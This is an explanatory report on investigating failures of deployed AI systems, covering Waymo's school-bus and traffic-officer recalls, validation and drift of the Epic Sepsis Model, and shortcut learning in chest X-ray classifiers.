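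NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22. A Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. By then, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

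Waymo says the first event it traced to the new software happened on the same day, but it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then continued. The Atlanta car stopped, so there may have been two events.

Of the five questions for classifying a failure, the first answered "no" is question 3, because the software misjudged what the bus was going to do. The answer to question 4 is also "no", because the car would have had to stay stopped even if the bus, with its stop arm out, really had been waiting for it to move. Waymo addressed this second error by changing the software so that it no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for the bus. This is sensible because the legal duty to stop shouldn't depend on a guess about what the bus will do. But Waymo doesn't mention correcting the guess itself, which could still cause trouble where no such rule overrides it.

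A similar conflict seems to have contributed to Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones, where the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's recall report.

### What happened after the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On October 30 the company decided to send out a hotfix, an update outside its normal schedule, and installed it between November 5 and 17. When Waymo filed the recall on December 10, all 3,067 vehicles it covered already had the update, so the recall recorded the defect but required no further repair. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last on November 14, and reported no collisions.

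The school district in Austin soon complained that the violations hadn't stopped. According to a memo quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, five occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo disagreed. These violations are weak evidence that the fix doesn't work, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

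The later incidents are stronger evidence. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a November 24 email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) noted that the district had documented 19 incidents. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by December 1 (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News, although Education Week (2026) reported 23 later that month.

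At least one of these violations, the January 12 case in which a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, had a different immediate cause. The hotfix may have worked as intended and still left other ways for a car to pass a bus. Other causes may also have existed before August. Education Week reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and the software Waymo recalled can't have caused any that happened before August 20.

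On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall repair was adequate. Most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

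The Austin figures alone can't account for that majority. Only about five of the 24 violations came after the district's November letter, so NHTSA must have counted many incidents from later in 2026, from other cities or from Waymo's own monitoring. The total is confidential. Claims Journal, which carried a Reuters story, put the number of violations in Austin at 19. That figure is probably out of date, because it matches the district's count from a year earlier.

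Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited. Austin's buses carry cameras that record such violations, so a lack of citations is stronger evidence there than in a city that relies on police officers.

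The fix could have worked even though most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and NHTSA had up to a year of later incidents to count. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year, the monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters. But Waymo's reply makes this less likely. If the incidents, and not just the citations, stopped in March, then most of them happened within about four months of the fix, and the original update did much less than Waymo had hoped.

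In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that Waymo followed the same pattern with school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Each time, it tried a quick repair and more incidents followed. His account of the sequence is fair, but we can't yet tell from the public record whether the school bus repair failed or was too narrow.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires video of each incident, along with the paths the software predicted for other road users and the path it planned for the car. An investigator could use this evidence to find out whether the software in a car that drove off had predicted that the school bus would move. NHTSA also asks how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

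### When a police officer disappears from view

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and described the failure as not staying stopped for hand signals.

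Most likely, the officer signaled the car to wait, a passing vehicle or pedestrian hid the officer, and the software went back to following the traffic light. If so, the car had understood the signal but failed to treat it as still in force once it could no longer see the officer.

It is difficult to choose how long a car should follow an officer's instruction. If the software drops the instruction after one second, a truck passing between the car and the officer is enough to send the car into cross traffic. If the instruction never expires, the car may block the intersection long after the officer has left. A better rule would keep the instruction in force until there is evidence that the situation has changed, such as a new signal from the officer or other cars in the same lane starting to move. An investigator should therefore ask for the software's record of the instruction, including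 when it began and what ended it. Detection scores for hand gestures would miss this kind of failure, since the car may have classified every visible gesture correctly.

### A child behind an SUV in Santa Monica

Prediction is hardest when the person the car might hit isn't visible yet. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts about such a case on January 23, 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo car, and ran into the road between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor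 injuries.

Waymo wrote in a blog post that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model of human reactions, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The NTSB hasn't published an impact speed or a comparison with a human driver.

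Waymo's comparison is plausible. If both drivers braked at 7 metres per second squared, its figures imply that the car started braking about 0.3 seconds before the human would have, which is a modest advantage for a computer. But the comparison assumes the human driver was going as fast as the car when the girl appeared, so it doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going slower.

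Even a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the crash. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15² = 225. A car going 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. The school zone's 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet before the crash site, where the limit was 25 mph.

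The car was going 8 mph below the limit, and many human drivers would have been going faster, so it would be unfair to call its driving reckless. It is more useful to ask whether the software had taken the school, the time of day and the queue into account, or was simply speeding up after its turn.

Software can allow for hidden people by marking the areas its sensors can't see and estimating the chance that someone will come out of them. Suppose hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily. The car should slow down whenever the chance that a child will run out is above about 1 in 10,000. On an ordinary street, the chance for each gap between parked cars might be 1 in 100,000, and slowing for every gap would make the car useless as a taxi. During drop-off at a school, the chance might be 1 in 1,000, so the car should slow down. (All these figures are invented.) The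 gaps look the same to the sensors in both places, so the higher estimate has to come from information about schools.

The answer to question 3 is "can't tell" until investigators know what probability the software assigned to someone emerging from behind the Suburban. Waymo could rerun the recording with the school removed from the map and the clock set to midnight. If the car drove at the same speed, the software probably made little use of the school or the time of day. The NTSB and NHTSA are investigating the crash.

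### Why ordinary driving teaches these rules badly

Recordings of human driving show a system that learns from them what people did, but usually not why. A recording of a driver stopping behind a school bus fits several rules: stop for flashing red lights, stop for large yellow vehicles, or stop when the car in front stops. All three give the right answer most of the time, but they give different answers when the yellow bus is parked and empty, or when the car in front breaks the law.

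Human drivers also set a bad example. The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and people were driving the other five. Four of those five went past while the Waymo car was waiting. A system trained to copy typical behaviour on that street would have learned to pass the bus.

This problem is worse in rare situations. If an officer directs traffic in one of every 10,000 training clips, a model that ignores officers can still be right in 99.99% of clips, so training does little to correct it. Developers can give rare clips more weight, but they have to find them first, and a few dozen examples of one city's police won't cover every uniform and gesture.

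Some rules depend on a person's role more than on any movement. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan describes a rolling roadblock, in which a California police car zigzags slowly across a freeway with its lights on to hold back traffic. A Waymo car tried to drive past one. Hogan didn't know what a rolling roadblock was when he first encountered one either, but he stayed behind it because he assumed the officer had a reason. He also asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Better gesture recognition wouldn't answer this, because the gesture could be identical to an officer's.

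Programmers can write some of these rules directly, as Waymo seems to have done for school buses. A written rule doesn't need thousands of examples, and an investigator can read it. But the rule works only if perception detects the conditions that trigger it, and someone must specify which rule takes priority when two conflict. Waymo's old rule about not blocking buses was probably reasonable until a new prediction method began to trigger it at the wrong time.

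### Research on predicting rare behaviour

Researchers have collected rare situations for training and testing. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Waymo, published *WOD-E2E*, a collection of 4,021 driving segments, totalling about 12 hours, chosen to show situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Most earlier tests measured how far a predicted path was from the one the recorded driver took, which penalises a different but equally safe choice. For *WOD-E2E*, human raters scored several possible paths, and a model does well if its path is close to one they rated highly.

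In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) describe the model that did best in Waymo's 2025 competition on this data, which also learned from language. They trained the three-billion-parameter model on ordinary and rare driving, with written descriptions generated by a much larger model, and then refined it with fewer than 500 examples of the raters' preferences. Before that refinement, it scored 8.12 on the validation data, almost the same as the recorded expert driving.

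That is impressive, but the test covers only the next five seconds. A school bus may stand with its lights flashing for a minute, and a car that waits correctly for the first five seconds can still drive off after twenty. So the test wouldn't reliably catch the school-bus failure, or a car that forgets an officer's instruction.

*Alpamayo-R1*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a model that generates a short explanation before it produces a path. The training examples link each driving decision to its causes, such as a pedestrian about to cross. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a comparable model that produced only paths. In a test car, Alpamayo-R1 ran in 99 milliseconds, fast enough to use while driving.

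Reasoning in words could help vehicles handle school buses and officers because language models are trained on text about them. Such a model may interpret a stop arm correctly even if its training included few driving examples of one. Waymo also uses a model that handles images and language to interpret unusual scenes, but its cars still passed stopped school buses in late 2025. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether that model assessed any of those scenes, so the incidents aren't a clear test of the approach.

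Investigators should be careful with the model's written explanations, which may not match its actions. Wang and colleagues improved the agreement between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37% with extra training, which implies that the two had often disagreed. For example, the model could output "stopped for school bus" as the car begins to move. Even an explanation that matches the action may not have caused it. An investigator can test this by changing the explanation, for instance from "bus loading children" to "bus parked", while keeping the images the same. If the planned path doesn't change, the explanation probably had little influence on it.

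Simulation is another way to produce rare examples. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates realistic camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant on the road. A developer could use such a tool to hide a traffic officer behind a truck for one second, then three, then ten, and find out when the car starts to move. But the people and vehicles in a simulation behave as the simulator predicts. If the simulator and the car's software make the same wrong prediction about a waiting school bus, the car can pass the test and still make that mistake on the road.

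## Testing a clinical risk score when patients or practice change

When a risk score becomes less accurate, there is often no single event to investigate, as there is after a car crash, so a hospital has to compare the scores with what happened to thousands of patients. Researchers call this comparison external validation when the patients were not in the data the developers used. A hospital needs it before adopting a score, and again when its patients, treatments or record-keeping change.

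The main example here is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems sells health-records software to hospitals, and the model uses those records to score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a rebuilt one in 2022.

### What to settle before measuring

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a rule to the records, and there are several rules. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared the newer version's scores with three of them, using 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals run by Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US:

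| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (international consensus) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 (Medicare quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Anyone who picks the definition afterwards could make the model look better or worse. The definition also sets the time of onset, which affects how early a warning seems. At the balanced threshold, the median warning came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. But in a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before that onset. They may have been more willing to treat in a survey than on a busy ward, but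 a warning that comes before Sepsis-3 onset could still come after a doctor would have started treatment.

The hospital should also set the alert threshold in advance, based on how many alerts its staff can handle. It can't safely borrow another hospital's threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied four health systems and found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

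Test results also depend on the time window, since an alert on Monday for sepsis that begins on Friday could count as a success or a false alarm. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. Judged once per hospitalisation, the newer version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of its alerts were true. Checking each prediction against the next eight hours lowered these figures to 0.62 and 4%. The first method makes the model look better because it leaves out false alarms that septic patients set off days before they became ill. The second is closer to what a nurse experiences.

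With these choices fixed, the hospital can measure discrimination (usually as AUROC), calibration and the number of alerts. Dutta and colleagues found an average gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk under Sepsis-3, which is larger than the average risk of 2.9%. The scores aren't meant as probabilities, so a doctor who reads a score of 60 as a 60% risk will badly misjudge the patient's risk.

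The hospital should repeat each measurement by subgroup, because an overall figure can hide poor performance in one group. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below septic patients, which raises the overall AUROC.

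### The 2021 test at Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. They defined sepsis by combining public health criteria with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. They counted a hospitalisation as flagged if the score reached 6 before sepsis began, or at any time if it never did. Their published totals imply these results:

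| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value 12%. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and calibration was poor.

In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained part of the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model developed this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and finding cases they miss does not count as a success.

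Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model. The threshold objection is weak because a higher threshold would have cut false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The tuning objection is stronger, since the newer version is tuned to each hospital and does better.

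Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who might otherwise have been missed, as they triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. To find them, staff would have had to assess 6,971 patients, or 38 for each one found. The 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis, although Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, described them as 7% of the patients clinicians missed.

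### Scores that follow the doctors

An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and moved the cut-off for which scores counted:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
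| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of the tests and treatments (lactate measurements, blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids) before the patient met the criteria. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score would rise, and a later diagnosis would make the score look predictive.

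This leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, perhaps because less information is available early in a stay. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so a good part of that drop may reflect the difficulty of the task.

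Missing tests also affect the score. The newer version is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. A score that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of the total, although there is little to predict when a patient is already septic on arrival. A hospital could improve the score's coverage by speeding up its laboratory, without changing the software.

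New coding habits can also create an apparent change. If a hospital starts billing milder infections as sepsis, a validation based on billing codes will show more cases and probably more misses, even if the patients are the same.

Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that hospitals had published evidence of benefit. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson cited antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. According to Dutta and colleagues, the 44% comes from a before-and-after study that identified sepsis patients through billing codes. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die before the alerts begin. If more vigilant staff then record 50 extra mild cases, of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alerts saved no one. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that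 found no improvement in antibiotic timing.

Epic is right that accuracy and benefit differ, because an alert can speed up care even when a doctor already suspects the problem. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports an 18% reduction in mortality with another Epic score, which predicts deterioration in general. That alert called the rapid response team automatically, so the team may have contributed as much to the benefit as the score did.

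### When the patients change

Positive predictive value falls when sepsis becomes rarer, as on the quieter ward described earlier. Where *p* is the share of patients with sepsis,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 1,000 patients produce these alerts:

| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
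|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 47% | 14% |

A hospital that validates a score in intensive care and then extends it to general wards could see a drop like this. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and often they don't. Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 0.7% of hospitalisations among patients under 34 and 7% among those over 69. The higher prevalence alone would have made alerts far more reliable in the older group, but specificity fell from 99% in the younger group to 68% in the older, so the share of alerts that were true fell from 23% to 14%. Many older patients have abnormal results for reasons other than sepsis.

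Covid-19 changed the mix of patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the sepsis model's first version, at most one per patient per day. Between three weeks before each health system's first Covid case and three weeks after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

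Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which kept healthier patients away, but this can't explain the whole rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14% of the 6,634 patients. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients or from a change in how the model scored them. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that the extra alerts were wrong. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

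Some alerts may have correctly identified sepsis but still prompted the wrong response, because hospitals had built their procedures around bacterial infection. Covid-related sepsis also became less deadly. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found that its mortality at five Massachusetts hospitals fell from 33% in early 2020 to 15% in late 2022, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed near 14.5%. A score calibrated on deaths from Covid-related sepsis in the first wave would have predicted about twice the actual risk for these patients by late 2022.

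### The newer version

The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses a large set of decision trees instead of logistic regression. It also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now recommends training the model on each hospital's own data before use.

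The later version of the sepsis score is clearly better than the first. In 227,091 encounters, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the later version, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the later version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also reported no significant loss in this kind of test, although under Sepsis-3 the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. Another measure of accuracy rose at the same time, so that restriction may have changed which patients they were comparing.

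False alarms remain the main weakness. At the threshold that catches 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If each alert is judged separately over 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the workload but can hide a true alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones in the same patients.

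It isn't clear how much local training helps, because none of these studies compared versions with and without it on the same patients. Tuttle and colleagues used the version without it and got 0.86 per hospitalisation, in the middle of the range for locally trained versions. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the newer version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

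### When a score changes its own outcomes

Once staff act on a score, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose it flags 200 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without extra care. Doctors treat them early and prevent half the cases. The records now show sepsis in 30 of the 200, so the score's positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 30% to 15% because early treatment prevented the other 30 cases. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk such patients face without extra care, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma.

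Alerts can also make the score look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient with failing kidneys and no infection. The patient then meets the definition, and the alert counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the sites switched to the newer version. That is only partly reassuring, since the older version was already sending alerts at all four sites and could have had the same effect.

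The cleanest solution is to record the score before launch without showing it to staff, as Dutta and Tuttle and their colleagues did. After launch, a hospital could withhold some alerts at random, but this is hard to justify if it believes the alerts save lives. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) instead propose using causal inference to adjust for treatment. Such methods generally require knowing the reasons for treatment, which hospital records often leave out.

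### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Hospitals need a rule for when to act. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives the example of reviewing a model quarterly and validating it again if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or AUROC drops below 0.72. Quarterly reviews would have been too slow in March 2020. A weekly count of alerts per patient would have shown the change sooner, and hospitals can do it without waiting to learn who developed sepsis.

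Recalibration is the smallest repair. For a logistic model, the hospital keeps the total *z* that the model computes for each patient and replaces it with

*z*′ = *a* + *bz*

Recalibration sets *a* and *b* so that predicted risks match recent outcomes. If sepsis falls from 10% to 2% of patients and nothing else changes, *b* stays at 1 and *a* is about −1.7. A patient whose estimated risk was 27% now gets an estimate of 6%. Recalibration needs far less data than retraining because it estimates only two numbers, though there may still be too few cases if the outcome is rare. But as long as *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked, so it couldn't have raised an AUROC of 0.47.

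Retraining can change how a model ranks patients, because it can give inputs new weights or drop some, such as antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues' hospitals trained the newer version on about 250,000 encounters. In April 2020, no hospital had nearly that many encounters from the pandemic, and a model trained on the first wave would soon have been out of date. A retrained model is in effect a new model, so it needs its own validation on patients it wasn't trained on.

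| Repair | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The ranking is still good but the risks are too high or too low | Hides a ranking problem in some subgroup |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed, and there are enough recent cases | Learns from outcomes that treatment or alerts have altered |
| Withdraw | The score adds nothing to clinicians' judgment, or alerts overwhelm staff | Loses the true alerts |

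A hospital can withdraw a score temporarily or only in part. It can stop the alerts but keep computing the scores in the background, as the four health systems did with the first version after they switched. This lets it collect the data it needs without interrupting nurses, and then decide whether recalibration or retraining would work.

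## Testing medical image readers on unfamiliar scanners and rare findings

An investigator can see antibiotics in a sepsis score's list of inputs and test the score without them, but an image reader has no such list. A typical research model for chest X-rays takes in 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values, and its training determines which patterns in them affect the answer. Some of those patterns may come from the hospital, the scanner or an earlier treatment. A model that relies on them can do well in testing and fail elsewhere, so researchers also test it on images that differ from its training data in a known way.

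### An unfamiliar hospital

The simplest test is to train a model without one hospital's images and then try it on them. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the others. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from those two sources and 0.82 on images from Indiana.

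The 0.93 overstated the model's performance even at the hospitals it came from. The same model's AUROC was 0.81 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.73 on NIH's alone. The combined figure is higher because most pairs of a pneumonia case and a non-case pair a Mount Sinai case with an NIH non-case, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.86. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray recognised NIH and Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time.

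The starting figure was inflated, so the drop to 0.82 is less alarming than it looks. In Indiana, the pooled model did at least as well as models trained on only one hospital's images (0.73 and 0.76), though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few for a precise comparison.

Covid-19 produced an extreme version of this problem. Some developers took all their Covid X-rays from one collection and all their other X-rays from another, so a model could get every answer right by telling the collections apart. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington trained models this way, and accuracy fell by half on X-rays from other sources, according to the university's Allen School (2021). The models responded to cues such as text markers and the patient's position. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the team trained models on images from a single region, which should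 have differed less. DeGrave thought hospitals had rarely, if ever, used such models to treat patients.

### An unfamiliar scanner

Even a model trained on images from a single hospital can learn to use differences between scanners as clues to disease. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta, while its emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. Zech and colleagues trained a network that told the two groups of images apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with light and dark reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images.

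Researchers can test for scanner effects by training a model on images from every machine but one, then testing it on images from that one. The comparison is unfair if sicker patients go to one of the machines, as they did at Mount Sinai. The best design is to image the same patients on both machines being compared. This is easy to justify for photographs of the eye but harder for X-rays, because a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. Otherwise, researchers can match patients by age, ward and diagnosis, or compare images from the weeks just before and after a hospital replaces a machine.

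Equipment can vary a lot within one programme. The cameras in Thailand's national eye screening ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022).

A model's performance may depend on more than which machine took the image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that it can depend on properties of the image signal that hospitals don't record, and that subtle changes in how staff take images can lower accuracy without triggering alarms for unfamiliar input. Results can also differ between two sets of images from one institution for unidentified reasons. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a Covid-19 model had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution.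 The second set ran almost a year further into the pandemic, so the patients may have changed as well as the images.

### Subgroups within a diagnosis

A model can also fail on one kind of patient at the hospital where developers trained it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then measured the two groups separately:

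| Patients with a collapsed lung | Share of cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUROC was 0.87, but the model did much worse on patients without a drain. They needed it most, because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are being treated. The positive predictive values differ partly because there were four times as many cases with drains as without, but that can't explain the difference in AUROC.

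A model can perform worse on some subgroups even if it doesn't rely on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip-fracture model that had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98% of all fractures, but only 90% of the subtle ones. The 90% is imprecise because there were only 38 subtle fractures, but these are also the fractures a tired doctor is most likely to miss.

Reviewing errors works only if the reviewer notices the pattern. Specialists can instead label subgroups in advance, but this takes a lot of time and misses any subgroup they don't think of. A third method groups the test images by how the network represents them internally and compares the groups' error rates. Among patients with collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the method hardly separated the known subgroups.

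According to the 2026 spectral study, grouping images by the network's own representation can also miss differences in image acquisition, because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation. But Zech and colleagues found that their model's internal features largely separated Mount Sinai's images from the rest. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents a method for hospitals that lack the scanner or patient data needed to define subgroups.

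### How to prove that a model uses a shortcut

The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 suggests that the model responded to drains, but other explanations are possible. For example, patients with drains may have had larger collapses, which are easier to detect.

One test is to edit the image. In an invented example, a model gives an X-ray with a drain a score of 0.85, and the score falls to 0.40 after a researcher digitally erases the drain. Erasing can leave traces that also change the score, so the researcher should erase a similar strip elsewhere in the original image for comparison. If that lowers the score only to 0.83, removing the drain probably caused most of the earlier drop. Adding a drain to a healthy person's X-ray should then raise the score.

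Another test is to remove the suspected cue from every test image, for instance by cropping out the corners where text markers appear, and measure accuracy again. This doesn't work for cues spread across the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the markers wouldn't have hidden it.

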